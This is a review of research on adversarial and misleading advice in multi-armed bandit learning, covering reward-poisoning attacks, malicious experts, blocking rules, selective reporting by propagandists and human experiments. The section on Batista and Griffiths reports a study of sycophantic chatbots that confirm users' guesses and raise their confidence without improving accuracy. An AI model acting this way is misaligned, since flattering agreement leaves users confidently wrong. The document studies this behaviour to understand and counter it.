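With two arms, $\sigma=1/2$ and a million rounds, the attacker needs to report about 40,000 false successes for a worthless target and 20,000 false failures for the other arm. If the attacker knows that the target's average reward is 1/2, about 125 false failures for the other arm are enough. In an experiment where the target was the film *Glitter*, which had 11 positive ratings out of 669, UCB chose the film in every round after the attack.

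This learner treats its whole starting log as accurate, and the log contains few genuine results. Zeng, Poon and colleagues leave open how the attack's cost changes with a larger log, or with a learner that discounts or checks old records. For an advisor, the result means disparaging the alternatives may be enough to promote a mediocre option, but to promote a very bad one, the advisor must also praise it.

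### Why an advisor has a harder job

An attacker who falsifies rewards doesn't have to convince the learner of anything, but an advisor has to convince it some of the time. If the advisor attributes every win on the risky arm to luck, and the learner records the wins it believes were luck as losses, the learner must believe the advisor more than one time in six for the risky arm to look worse in the long run. If the learner deletes those wins from its records instead, it must believe the advisor more than one time in three.

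A win that an advisor has explained away stays in the learner's log, whereas the true reward is lost after an interception. In the first example, the UCB learner has about 66 wins in 110 trials after a million rounds. If it finds that the advisor was lying, it can restore all of these wins at once, which raises its average for the risky arm from 0 to 0.6 without new trials. The learner can also use the log to check whether the excuses are believable as a whole. An arm that wins half the time has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing 166 or more wins in 276 trials.

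An advisor who repeatedly dismisses wins as luck is more likely to be dishonest. In the earlier example, half of all advisors honestly point out the one win in five that is luck, and the other half call every win luck. If the lucky wins occur independently, the probability that the advisor is honest is 1/6 after the first comment. If the advisor also dismisses the next two wins, that probability falls below 1%. The learner should therefore stop listening after three comments, whereas the attack on UCB needs at least 66.

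A hostile advisor could hide by commenting on only one win in five. If the learner records those wins as losses, the risky arm appears to win 48% of the time, which is still below the safe arm. But the gap is so small that a UCB learner would try the risky arm about 69,000 times in a million rounds, and the advisor would need about 8,300 comments. If the learner discards those wins instead, the risky arm appears to win about 55% of the time and the attack fails. The advisor could also blame all the wins on one lasting cause, such as a faulty machine. An honest advisor would also repeat itself if the machine were faulty, but the learner could inspect the machine.

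None of this helps a greedy learner much. If the learner discards each win that the advisor calls luck, its estimate stays at 1/2 until the first loss, and then it never pulls the risky arm again. On average, the advisor has to explain away only 1.5 wins, too few for the learner to see a pattern.

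## Recommending worse arms and reporting only some results

An advisor can harm a learner without changing the learner's rewards or commenting on them. It can recommend the safe arm, or report other people's losses on the risky arm and leave out their wins. The learner's own log stays accurate in both cases, but the learner can use it to judge the advice only after playing the arms that the advice is about.

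### Weighting experts by their results

EXP4 is the standard algorithm for bandits with expert advice. It gives each expert a weight that depends on how well that expert's advice has worked so far. In each round, every expert $i$ states a probability $\xi_i(a)$ for each arm $a$. The learner averages these probabilities using the weights, and draws an arm $a_t$ from the resulting distribution $p_t$. After receiving the reward $r_t$, it updates every weight:

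$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;w_i\,\exp\!\left(-\eta\,\xi_i(a_t)\,\frac{1-r_t}{p_t(a_t)}\right).$$

An expert therefore loses weight when an arm it favoured gives the learner a poor reward. Dividing by $p_t(a_t)$ corrects for bandit feedback. If the learner chooses an arm a tenth of the time, it sees that arm's poor rewards a tenth as often, so it penalises the experts who favour the arm ten times as much for each one. The constant $\eta$ sets how much the weights change in response.

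With $N$ experts, $K$ arms and a suitable $\eta$, the learner's expected loss compared with the best single expert is at most

$$\sqrt{2\,T K\ln N}.$$

Suppose one expert always recommends the risky arm and another the safe one. Over a million rounds, the bound on the learner's loss is about 1,700 wins, compared with a loss of 100,000 for a learner that never plays the risky arm. If 999 hostile experts recommend the safe arm, the bound rises only to about 5,300, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of experts. The bound holds even if the hostile experts coordinate, or give good advice until they have gained weight. Over 1,000 rounds, however, the bound with 999 hostile experts is 166 wins, which is more than the learner can lose.

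The guarantee compares the learner only with its best expert. If every expert recommends the safe arm, the learner matches the best expert but still averages a tenth of a win less per round than it would with the best arm. It can easily protect itself by adding one artificial expert for each arm, which always recommends that arm. The guarantee then also compares the learner with the best arm.

EXP4 also weights experts using the rewards the learner records. If an advisor persuades the learner to record each win on the risky arm as half a reward, weight shifts to the experts who recommend the safe arm, and the honest expert loses influence even though it correctly recommended the risky arm.

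### A malicious expert who sometimes tells the truth

An older rule, multiplicative weights, applies when the learner finds out after each round how good every expert's advice was. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies this rule with two experts who predict a yes-or-no outcome. The honest expert is right with probability $\mu$. The malicious one knows the outcome in advance and chooses in each round whether to lie. The learner predicts the weighted average of the two answers, and its loss is the distance between that average and the truth. It then multiplies the weight of any expert who was wrong by a fixed factor $\epsilon$ below 1.

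Let $p$ be the malicious expert's share of the total weight. The learner's expected loss in the round is

$$1-\mu+\mu p\ \text{ after a lie},\qquad (1-\mu)(1-p)\ \text{ after a true answer}.$$

A lie always does more damage in the current round than the truth, but it lowers the liar's weight whenever the honest expert is right. Etesami and colleagues prove that a malicious expert who must fix its whole plan in advance can do little better than lie every time. They conclude that the rule is not robust, because this simple strategy does nearly as much damage as a sophisticated one.

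That damage is small, though. Suppose the honest expert is right 60% of the time, both experts start with equal weight, and each error halves an expert's weight. The liar's share of the weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on as the honest expert gives correct answers. However long the run, the liar adds at most about 1.3 to the loss the learner would have had by following the honest expert alone.

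An expert who can adapt does far more harm. *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) analyses a simple strategy that lies at one level of weight and tells the truth at the next one down. In the same example, the malicious expert lies while its share of the weight is 1/2. Once the honest expert gives a correct answer, that share drops to 1/3, and the malicious expert tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake. The mistake brings the malicious expert's share back to 1/2, and it starts lying again.

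At a share of 1/3, telling the truth reduces the learner's expected loss in that round from 0.60 to 0.27. The malicious expert accepts this because it can then lie at a share of 1/2, where the expected loss is 0.70. It spends 40% of the rounds lying and 60% telling the truth, which gives an average loss of

$$0.4\times0.70+0.6\times0.27\approx0.44.$$

Following the honest expert alone would have given the learner a loss of 0.40 per round, so over a million rounds the strategy adds about 40,000 to the loss, whereas constant lying adds 1.3. The strategy works only because the honest expert is sometimes wrong. If that expert were always right, the malicious one could never regain weight by agreeing with it.

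Harsher penalties make this worse. If each error cuts an expert's weight to a tenth, the same strategy raises the average loss to about 0.50, because one mistake by the honest expert undoes the whole penalty. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can push the average above $1-\mu^2$ in the long run, which is 0.64 here. They also prove that the average loss returns to $1-\mu$ if the penalties become milder over time, with a factor of $e^{-\eta_t}$ in round $t$, where $\eta_t=\sqrt{8\ln 2/t}$. The extra loss over a million rounds is then at most about 1,200. Over 1,000 rounds the bound is 37, only slightly less than the 40 that the simple strategy gains against the fixed penalty.

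The malicious expert in these results is unusually well informed. Etesami and colleagues also show that the best strategy for a malicious expert that knows nothing about the outcomes is to answer at random.

### Blocking sources of bad recommendations

Advice often comes from other learners facing the same arms, such as diners who recommend restaurants to each other. Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, model $n$ honest learners and $m$ malicious participants who pose as learners. Each honest learner proceeds as follows:

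1. It keeps a fixed set of about $K/n$ arms, chosen so that some honest learner always holds the best arm. It also has two places for arms that may change.
2. During a phase, it plays only these arms and chooses among them by UCB. Later phases last longer.
3. At the end of the phase, it asks a randomly chosen participant for a recommendation. An honest participant names the arm it played most during the phase, and a malicious one may name any arm.
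4. If the recommended arm is new to the learner, it replaces whichever of the two changeable arms the learner played less.
5. If the recommended arm does not become the learner's most played arm in the next phase, the learner blocks the participant who recommended it.

An earlier algorithm used the first four steps without blocking. If everyone is honest, the best arm spreads from learner to learner, and each learner explores only its own small share of the other arms. With a gap of $\Delta$ between the best arm and every other, each learner's regret is of order $(K/n)\log T/\Delta$, compared with $K\log T/\Delta$ for a learner on its own.

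A single malicious participant removes this benefit, however many honest learners there are. It only has to recommend arms at random. Every bad arm then keeps coming back, and UCB gives it enough trials to establish that it is bad. Vial and colleagues prove that, for the UCB setting they use in their simulations, each honest learner's regret is eventually at least about

$$\ln T\sum_{k\ge2}\frac{1}{\Delta_k},$$

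where $\Delta_k$ is the gap between arm $k$ and the best arm. A learner working alone has regret of the same order. The exploration bonus, which makes it hard to talk a UCB learner out of a good arm, here makes it easy to talk the learner into trying a bad one.

With blocking, regret falls to the order of

$$\min\left\{m+\frac Kn,\;K\right\}\frac{\log T}{\Delta}.$$

The length of a block grows with time. In the simplest version, a bad recommendation in round $t$ blocks its source until round $t^2$. A participant who recommends a bad arm in round 1,000 is blocked until round one million, and if they recommend another bad arm then, until round $10^{12}$. Early blocks are short because honest learners also recommend bad arms before they have enough data. A permanent block could cut a learner off from the one participant who knows the best arm.

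The theorem holds however the malicious participants behave. They may collude, observe everyone's rewards, or give good recommendations for a long time before misleading the honest learners. They may also outnumber the honest learners. With 100 arms, 25 honest learners and equal gaps, the order of the bound suggests that sharing helps with up to 95 malicious participants. With the theorem's constants included, this limit falls to 29 if blocks last until $t^2$.

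In a simulation with 100 arms, 25 honest learners and 10 malicious participants, blocking cut regret to less than half that of the earlier algorithm. The theorem itself says little about runs of ordinary length, because the bound has a second part that does not depend on $T$. One of its terms is of the order of

$$\left(\frac{S}{\Delta^2}\right)^{2\beta\eta/(\beta-1)},$$

where $S$ is the size of a learner's fixed set, $\beta$ controls the length of the phases and $\eta$ the length of the blocks. With the values from the simulation, this comes to about $10^{20}$.

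Blocking works because a learner who follows a recommendation to play an arm sees how the arm performs and can block the advisor if it does badly. Following advice to avoid an arm produces no such evidence, so the learner has no reason to block the advisor. The malicious participants in this model cannot advise against an arm. They can waste the learners' time, but the best arm stays in some honest learner's fixed set whatever they say. An advisor who dismisses wins as luck could also cause a learner to block honest sources. If a friend recommends the risky arm and the learner discounts the arm's wins, the arm appears to do badly and the learner blocks the friend.

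### When only neighbours can talk

The 2020 theorem assumes that every participant can ask every other for a recommendation. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) shows that the same blocking rule can fail badly when participants can talk only to their neighbours. In the paper's worst case, there are as many honest learners as arms. The learners are connected in a line, and all share one malicious neighbour. They must pass the best arm down the line, and the malicious neighbour can time its recommendations so that the honest learners keep blocking each other.

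The best arm may then take on the order of $\exp(\exp(n/3))$ rounds to reach the end of the line. For $n = 15$ learners, this is about $10^{64}$ rounds, ignoring constants. Until then, the last learner's regret grows almost in proportion to $T$, so a rule meant to protect honest learners leaves some of them worse off than if they had worked alone.

The 2022 paper repairs the rule with one more condition. A learner blocks a source only if the recommended arm does badly and the learner's own opinion of which arm is best has not changed recently. A learner that is still changing its mind has little basis for judging anyone else. Under the new rule, regret on any connected network is of the order of

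$$\left(\frac Kn+d_{\text{mal}}\right)\frac{\log T}{\Delta},$$

plus a term that does not grow with $T$, where $d_{\text{mal}}$ is the number of malicious participants directly connected to the learner. In the long run, malicious participants elsewhere in the network do no lasting harm. Vial and colleagues also ran simulations on random networks. When each pair of participants had a one-in-two chance of being connected, the old rule could do worse than no blocking at all, and at one in four it could do worse than learning alone.

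### Results from an expert who plays the wrong arm

An expert may show the learner its results instead of naming an arm. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, study a learner that sees an expert's rewards without knowing which arm produced them. If the expert always plays the best arm, the learner can still use these rewards to rule out worlds in which the best arm would give different rewards. It multiplies its prior belief in each possible world by the probability that the best arm in that world would have produced the expert's results.

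Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that for Thompson sampling such data lower the usual limit on expected regret to

$$C\sqrt{T\,\bigl(H-I\bigr)}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $H$ measures the learner's initial uncertainty about which arm is best, and $I$ is how much the expert's data are expected to reduce that uncertainty. If the best arm is equally rewarding in every possible world, $I$ is zero and the data are useless.

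Suppose the learner knows that the safe arm wins 50% of the time and that the risky arm wins either 60% or 40% of the time, with equal probability. If the learner assumes that the expert plays the better arm, it expects the expert to win 60% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. The risky arm's true rate is 60%, but a hostile expert plays the safe arm and truthfully reports the results. After 1,000 results with the typical 500 wins, the learner's odds are about 700 million to one that the risky arm's rate is 40%. Under Thompson sampling, it will then almost never try that arm.

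If the expert plays the safe arm in only a quarter of the rounds, its win rate is 57.5%, and the learner still reaches the right conclusion but needs about twice as many results. The outcome changes at a share of almost exactly one half. Above that, the win rate is closer to what the learner expects in the wrong world, and more data make it surer of the wrong answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find the same two regimes in general. A slightly unreliable expert slows learning, while a hostile one whose influence on the data passes a threshold leaves the learner "confidently wrong", with regret that grows in proportion to $T$.

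They suggest that the learner should form beliefs about the expert's choices as well as the arms. In the example, a learner that considers every mixture of the two arms equally likely would learn nothing from a 50% win rate, because an expert who plays only the safe arm would produce that rate in either world. The learner would stay at even odds and could test the risky arm itself. A 60% win rate would still indicate the good world, because no mixture produces it in the bad one.

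The method assumes that the expert keeps to one mixture throughout and cannot invent results. An expert who plays well at first and then switches violates the first assumption, much like the malicious expert who tells the truth to regain weight. The method also requires an approximation, because the exact update quickly becomes too complicated to compute.

### A propagandist who reports only true results

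A hostile advisor can let others pull the arms and choose which of their results to pass on. The tobacco industry did this from the 1950s. In 1954 its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet emphasising studies favourable to smoking. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) model the practice as a bandit problem in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*.

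A group of scientists compares an established method that succeeds half the time with a new one that succeeds slightly more often. They know how much the two success rates differ, but not which method is better. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better. In every round, those who think the new method is probably better try it $n$ times, while the others stay with the old method and produce no new evidence. Scientists share their results with their neighbours in the network, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

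Policy makers do no experiments. They start out doubtful about the new method and hear from some scientists and a propagandist. The propagandist sees every study but passes on only those in which the new method did worse than the old one is expected to do. These studies are all sound, and the propagandist reports them accurately.

In simulations with 20 scientists, ten trials per study and a true success rate of 55%, the scientists could become more than 99% sure of the better method while the policy makers became convinced of the worse one. Without the propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. Policy makers were harder to deceive when they heard from more scientists or when the difference between the methods was larger. These results exclude runs in which the scientists settled on the worse method, which made up at most about a tenth of the total.

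A short calculation shows where the balance lies. Under Bayes' rule only a study's lead matters, meaning its successes minus its failures. At a success rate of 55%, a ten-trial study has an average lead of 1. About 26% of such studies have a negative lead, and if the propagandist passes on only these, it contributes an average lead of −0.79 for every study the scientists carry out. With 20 scientists testing the new method, that comes to −15.8 per round. A policy maker therefore has to hear directly from at least 16 of the 20 for the evidence to point the right way on average. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

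| Trials per study | Studies with a negative lead | Average lead of all studies | Propagandist's contribution per study | Scientists a policy maker must hear from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.1 | −0.45 | more than 20 |
| 10 | 26% | 1 | −0.79 | 16 |
| 100 | 13% | 10 | −0.8 | 2 |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 100 | −0.01 | 1 |

Large studies give the propagandist few misleading results to report. Weatherall and colleagues found in simulations that the propagandist had almost no influence once studies were large enough. When they divided the same number of trials among more, smaller studies, the policy makers' beliefs became less accurate.

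The calculation counts a study twice if a policy maker hears of it from both the scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as a realistic effect of repetition. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but could still mislead policy makers. In the ten-trial example, a policy maker would then need to hear from 9 of the 20 scientists to avoid being misled.

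More scientists do not necessarily help. If a policy maker can follow only a fixed number of them, the rest mainly give the propagandist more unlucky studies. A long scientific debate can also harm the public. Slow agreement often helps scientists by keeping them from settling too early on the wrong method, but if the propagandist is winning, each round moves the policy makers further from the truth.

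The policy makers go wrong because they treat the propagandist's studies as a fair sample. Suppose 20 scientists have each run a ten-trial study, and the propagandist passes on five with 18 successes in 50 trials. Taken at face value, these make it about 17 times more likely that the new method is worse. But a policy maker who knows that there were 20 studies, and that the propagandist shares every unfavourable one, can infer that the other 15 were neutral or favourable. Taking this into account makes it about 24 times more likely that the new method is better. The policy maker has to know how many studies there were, and the propagandist has reason to hide that number.

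A propagandist with money can also commission studies and publish only the unfavourable ones. This works best with tiny studies. Suppose the better method succeeds 55% of the time and the propagandist funds 50 trials. If these form one large study, published successes minus published failures average only about −1, because the study would usually favour the better method and go unpublished. Five studies of ten trials average about −4. Fifty single-trial studies average −22.5, because the propagandist can publish every failure and omit every success.

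Even someone without bad intentions can have a similar effect. In another version, a journalist reports one result for each side in every round, repeating an old one if necessary. The policy makers then take longer to accept the better method.

The policy makers are misled because they rely on other people's trials and see a distorted selection of them, not because there is too little exploration. The scientists keep testing the new method and eventually learn the truth. A policy maker who tried the new method and recorded every result would have evidence that the propagandist could not select.

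### Examples chosen to agree with the learner

Selection can mislead even if the advisor has no preferred conclusion and only wants to agree. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studies chatbots that tend to confirm what their users already believe. In its model, the user states a hypothesis $h^*$, and the chatbot replies with an example $d$ drawn from $p(d\mid h^*)$, the distribution of examples if the hypothesis were true. The user treats the example as an independent observation of the world and updates by Bayes' rule.

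Batista and Griffiths assume that the user picks the hypothesis to state at random, in proportion to how strongly they believe each one. The examples then follow exactly the distribution that the user expected to see, so on average the belief in each hypothesis stays where it was:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\bigr]=p(h\mid d_0).$$

Here $d_0$ is the evidence the user had before the conversation and $d_1$ is the chatbot's example. A large group of users therefore gets no closer to the truth on average, but each user becomes more certain after seeing one confirming example after another.

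In the earlier example, a risky arm wins either 60% or 40% of the time, and users start at even odds. Suppose half of them suggest to the chatbot that the arm is good and half that it is bad. If the chatbot then keeps supplying examples that match each user's suggestion, after 100 examples a typical user puts the odds that their guess is right at more than 3,000 to one. Half the users end up wrong, whichever rate is true. If users instead always suggest the hypothesis they think is more likely, the average belief does move, but towards the hypothesis they already favoured.

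Learners in a bandit problem tend to stop trying an arm they think is bad, so they are less likely to discover that they have underrated an arm than that they have overrated one. This is called the hot stove effect. Because of it, a sycophantic advisor who agrees with an already pessimistic learner can lead them to abandon a good arm, even without hostile intent.

Batista and Griffiths tested their account with 557 online participants, who tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences. Its instructions differed between five groups:

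| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give examples that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% | not given here |
| Give examples that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Give random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The confirming examples all followed the rule. A participant who guessed "increases by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the rule and so does not reveal that the guess is wrong. A sequence such as 2, 8, 14 also follows the rule but refutes the guess.

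There is strong evidence that confirming examples raised confidence and contradicting ones lowered it, even among participants who never found the rule. The evidence on how the examples affected participants' chances of finding the rule is more mixed. The difference between the confirming and contradicting groups was not statistically significant, and the large gap between the default chatbot and random examples comes from an exploratory comparison. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. Even if 16% of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would still have been about 25%.

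The task was abstract and took a typical participant about five minutes. Batista and Griffiths note that it is unclear how far the findings extend to deeply held beliefs.

### Withholding results to encourage exploration

Selective disclosure can also make people explore more. Customers who each choose once have little reason to try an arm that looks worse, even if the result would help later customers. In incentivised exploration, which Slivkins introduces in his textbook, a platform tries to get them to try it without paying them. The basic method is to withhold past results and give each customer only a recommendation.

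Suppose every visit to the same restaurant is equally good. An old restaurant is worth either 0.2 or 0.8 and a new one either 0 or 0.9, with even odds in each case. The first customer expects 0.5 from the old restaurant and 0.45 from the new one, so they choose the old one. If the old restaurant turns out to be worth 0.8 and the platform publishes this, later customers will never try the new one, although it has an even chance of being better.

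The platform can instead keep the first result to itself. It recommends the new restaurant to the second customer whenever the old one was worth 0.2, and with probability $e$ when it was worth 0.8. A customer who receives this recommendation doesn't know which case applies. Following it is worthwhile if

$$\tfrac12\,(0.45-0.2)+\tfrac12\,e\,(0.45-0.8)\;\ge\;0,$$

which holds for $e$ up to about 0.71. The platform can therefore get the new restaurant tested most of the time even when the old one is good, and send all later customers to the better of the two.

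The propagandist also withholds true results, but it influences policy makers only if they misunderstand how it chooses which results to report. A policy maker who knew the propagandist's rule and the number of studies would draw the opposite conclusion. The customer, however, can know the platform's rule exactly and still do best by following the recommendation.

When the old restaurant is worth 0.8, the second customer loses an average of 0.35 by trying the new one for the benefit of later customers. They would refuse if they knew the first result, so the scheme fails if the first customer tells them how good the meal was. A friend who honestly shares results protects a learner from a propagandist, but here that sharing would stop customers from trying the new restaurant.

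## Experiments with human learners

Researchers have to measure how much bad advice changes people's choices, because people do not follow an exact rule such as UCB or EXP4. In the simplest experiments, participants read one false statement about an option and then choose many times with accurate feedback. In others, they learn from sources that lie or exaggerate, or face an opponent that decides when each option gives a reward.

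### A false instruction against real results

In *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018) gave participants three pairs of symbols (A and B, C and D, E and F). One symbol in each pair was rewarded more often, and participants had to find out which. Before choosing, they saw each symbol on its own for five seconds. D appeared with the message "This symbol has the best chance of being correct," but it was the worse symbol of its pair and was rewarded as often as F. Participants then made 80 choices within each pair and saw the result of every choice.

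The pairs C-D and E-F were equally difficult, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the instruction. According to the fitted regression, a typical participant chose the better symbol about 66% of the time from E and F, but only about 43% from C and D. Participants followed the instruction less as training went on, and they improved in every block of trials.

In a final test without feedback, participants chose between symbols from different pairs. D and F had produced rewards equally often, but the odds of choosing D over F were almost five to one. A typical participant chose a better symbol from another pair about 79% of the time when the alternative was F and about 53% of the time when it was D.

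Tardiff and colleagues tested 126 participants and excluded 23, mostly because they had not learned well enough on the two pairs that had no false instruction. The remaining 103 could learn from feedback, but were misled about one pair while learning the others from the same kind of evidence.

The instruction praised a bad option, whereas the gambler's advisor criticizes a good one. If learners can keep believing false praise through dozens of contrary results, they should believe false criticism for at least as long, because the hot stove effect leads them to avoid the criticized option and so see fewer results that contradict the advice.

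However, the false statement came from the experimenter, whom participants had little reason to suspect, so the result is probably closer to an upper limit on what a stranger with an obvious motive could achieve. The statement also came before any results, so participants did not have to reinterpret a win they had already seen.

### Biased learning or biased choice

A false instruction could distort what people learn or only what they choose. A model that Tardiff and colleagues take from earlier work by Doll and colleagues puts the distortion in the learning. Let $Q$ be the current estimate of the praised symbol, and let $\alpha_g$ and $\alpha_l$ be the ordinary learning rates for wins and losses. The instruction multiplies the first rate by $b_g$ and divides the second by $b_l$, where both numbers are at least 1:

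$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha_g b_g\,(1-Q)\ \text{ after a win},\qquad Q\leftarrow Q-\frac{\alpha_l}{b_l}\,Q\ \text{ after a loss}.$$

Results that agree with the instruction thus count for more, and results that disagree count for less. Suppose the ordinary rates are equal, $b_g$ and $b_l$ are both 2, and the symbol wins 40% of the time. Each win then moves the estimate with four times the force of a loss, and in the long run the estimate averages

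$$\frac{4\times0.4}{4\times0.4+0.6}\approx0.73.$$

This is the permanent discount on wins in reverse, and as with that discount, more trials do not remove the error.

Tardiff and colleagues propose instead that participants learn the true values but add a fixed bonus $\rho$ to the praised symbol's value whenever they choose. With $\rho=0.2$, someone who knows that C wins 60% of the time and D, the praised symbol, wins 40% is equally likely to pick either.

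Tardiff and colleagues fitted both models to the choices, along with a model that had no bias and one in which people abandon D only once they are confident that it wins less than half the time. The fixed bonus had the best overall fit in both training and the test. Its lead was clear in the test but less certain in training, where the probability that it was the most common model among participants was only 0.65, against 0.34 for the confidence model. But the size of each participant's fitted bonus tracked their errors on C and D much more closely (a correlation of −0.66) than the corresponding figure from the confidence model did (−0.23).

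Earlier work suggested the opposite. According to Tardiff and colleagues, Doll and colleagues found that biased learning best explained the test phase, but they found only weak evidence for a choice bias during training. The two research teams fitted somewhat different sets of models, so the question is still open.

If adversarial advice can act on choice directly, a learner may avoid an arm whose value it has estimated correctly. Once convinced that the advice was false, this learner could drop the bonus and use the values it already had, so it would recover faster than a learner with distorted estimates, who would have to learn them again. Experimenters could test this directly by telling participants after training that the instruction was wrong and checking whether their preference for D disappeared at once.

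### Why some people hold on longer

Both accounts give a role to the prefrontal cortex, which holds instructions in mind and may override the slower learning from reward in the striatum. Tardiff and colleagues looked for evidence of this in two genes that affect dopamine in these regions. The 15 participants with two copies of a COMT gene variant that slows the breakdown of prefrontal dopamine did worse on C and D than everyone else. Doll and colleagues had earlier found that a single copy made a difference in training, but Tardiff and colleagues did not find this.

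Seven people had both this COMT profile and a variant of a second gene. They did not learn to go against the instruction at all during training, and in the test all seven chose D over F every time. The pattern is striking, but seven people are too few to give it much weight.

Tardiff and colleagues also applied a weak electric current over the prefrontal cortex to see whether they could strengthen the bias. From the first block to the second, participants who received a sham current nearly doubled their odds of choosing C over D relative to their progress on E and F. Participants who received a current expected to make the prefrontal cortex more active did not improve. The groups did not differ over training as a whole, in the test, or in the fitted bonus, so this is weak evidence of cause and effect.

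Frydecka, Piotrowski and colleagues (2022), in *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders*, used a version with four pairs of symbols and a larger gap in reward rates. The falsely praised symbol was rewarded 30% of the time and its partner 80%. Before starting, participants had to identify the symbol they had been told was best, and those who got it wrong reread the instructions. An earlier study of 48 people with schizophrenia and 38 controls had found that the patients were less swayed by the instruction, which would fit weaker prefrontal control over learning. With 102 patients and 120 controls, Frydecka and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the instruction swayed the two groups, although the controls overcame it faster.

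### The first results and the learner's own choice

Whether a false belief takes hold may depend on the first few results. Pilditch and Custers (2018), in *Communicated beliefs about action-outcomes*, studied how a belief heard from someone else interacts with a person's own early evidence. They conclude that such a belief can prevail even when the long-run evidence does not support it and the person has no motive to uphold it. The pattern held across different contexts, lengths of evidence and probabilities.

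Their subtitle names "initial confirmation" as what leads people to adopt and keep unsupported beliefs. If so, an advisor who dismisses an early win as luck starts at a disadvantage, because the learner's first result contradicts the message. The comment would work better after a loss or two, which would seem to confirm it. An advisor who warns against the risky arm before the first trial is in a stronger position, since 40% of first trials on that arm are losses.

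People also favour evidence for their own choices when nobody advises them. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, had two groups of 20 people choose repeatedly between two options. One group saw only the result of the chosen option, and the other also saw what the rejected option would have paid. The first group learned more from good results than from bad ones. The second did the same for the chosen option but learned more from the rejected option's bad results than from its good ones.

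In some rounds both options paid out half the time, so there was no better option to find. Participants with a stronger bias still developed a stronger preference for one option. Palminteri and colleagues interpret this as part of a general tendency to give more weight to results that support a choice already made.

This tendency protects the gambler at first, because the gambler has chosen the risky arm and is inclined to credit its wins. Once the gambler switches to the safe arm, the same tendency helps the advisor. If a friend keeps playing the risky arm and honestly reports the results, the gambler would tend to underweight the reported wins because they come from a rejected option. If the gambler counted those wins at half weight, the risky arm would again seem worse than the safe one, however many honest reports arrived. Honest results from others may therefore not be enough to bring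 a person back to the risky arm. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment had small groups and did not include advisors or friends.

### Reports from sources known to lie

In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran hid the true results from their 204 participants. Participants chose between two slot machines, one paying 75% of the time and the other 25%, and after each choice one of three computerised sources reported whether the machine had paid. One source always told the truth, one told the truth 75% of the time and one 50%. The researchers told participants these rates, quizzed them beforehand and marked each source with stars. Participants earned a bonus for true rewards.

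A source that lies half the time conveys nothing, because its reports are as good as coin tosses. For someone who starts with a uniform belief about a machine, one favourable report from a source that is truthful with probability $c$ should raise the estimate from 1/2 to

$$\frac{1+c}{3}.$$

The table shows this standard alongside what participants did. "Effect on repeating" is a regression coefficient for how much more likely participants were to repeat a choice after a favourable report than after an unfavourable one. The last two columns give the change in the log-odds of choosing the machine again after one report, based on a model of participants' choices.

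| Source truthful | Ideal estimate after one good report | Effect on repeating | Learning from a good report | Learning from a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.61 | −0.03 |

Participants learned more from the more truthful sources, but they also learned from the source that carried no information. They were about five percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after it reported a reward, and learning from it lowered their accuracy. They knew that half its reports were false, but they had not been told that this made it uninformative, and some may not have realized it.

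The effect did not appear in a first study with 104 participants, who dealt with one pair of machines at a time instead of three pairs. Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore suggest that ignoring a worthless source takes mental effort, which people could not spare when they had three pairs to deal with. A learner comparing many arms may thus be easier to mislead than one comparing two.

Participants also reacted more strongly to the fully truthful source than either of two Bayesian models predicted. Its reports had the most influence when the previous report on the same pair had come from the source that lied half the time. The coefficient was then 0.69 higher than when the previous report had also come from the truthful source, a difference of about half the truthful source's average effect. Vidal-Perez and colleagues interpret this as a contrast effect, in which reliable information stands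 out against unreliable information.

Such a contrast could help an honest friend who speaks after a liar, but it could also make a single true result count for too much. A gambler who has just heard a dubious comment and then sees a genuine loss may stop choosing the arm because of that loss, even though one loss is weak evidence.

From the two sources that sometimes lied, participants learned almost entirely from good reports. Bad reports from these sources had no measurable effect on learning, as if participants dismissed them as lies but accepted the good ones. An advisor known to lie would therefore gain little by reporting losses on the risky arm, and might do better to falsely report wins on the safe one.

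The evidence that disinformation itself strengthens this positivity bias is mixed. Relative to the overall amount of learning, the bias was more than twice as large for the sources that sometimes lied as for the truthful one. In absolute terms, it did not differ between the sources in the main study, though it did in the first study. A habit of repeating choices can produce a similar pattern, and Vidal-Perez and colleagues estimate that it explains part, but not all, of the relative difference. The editors and reviewers at *eLife*, which published the work, ask for further evidence on this point.

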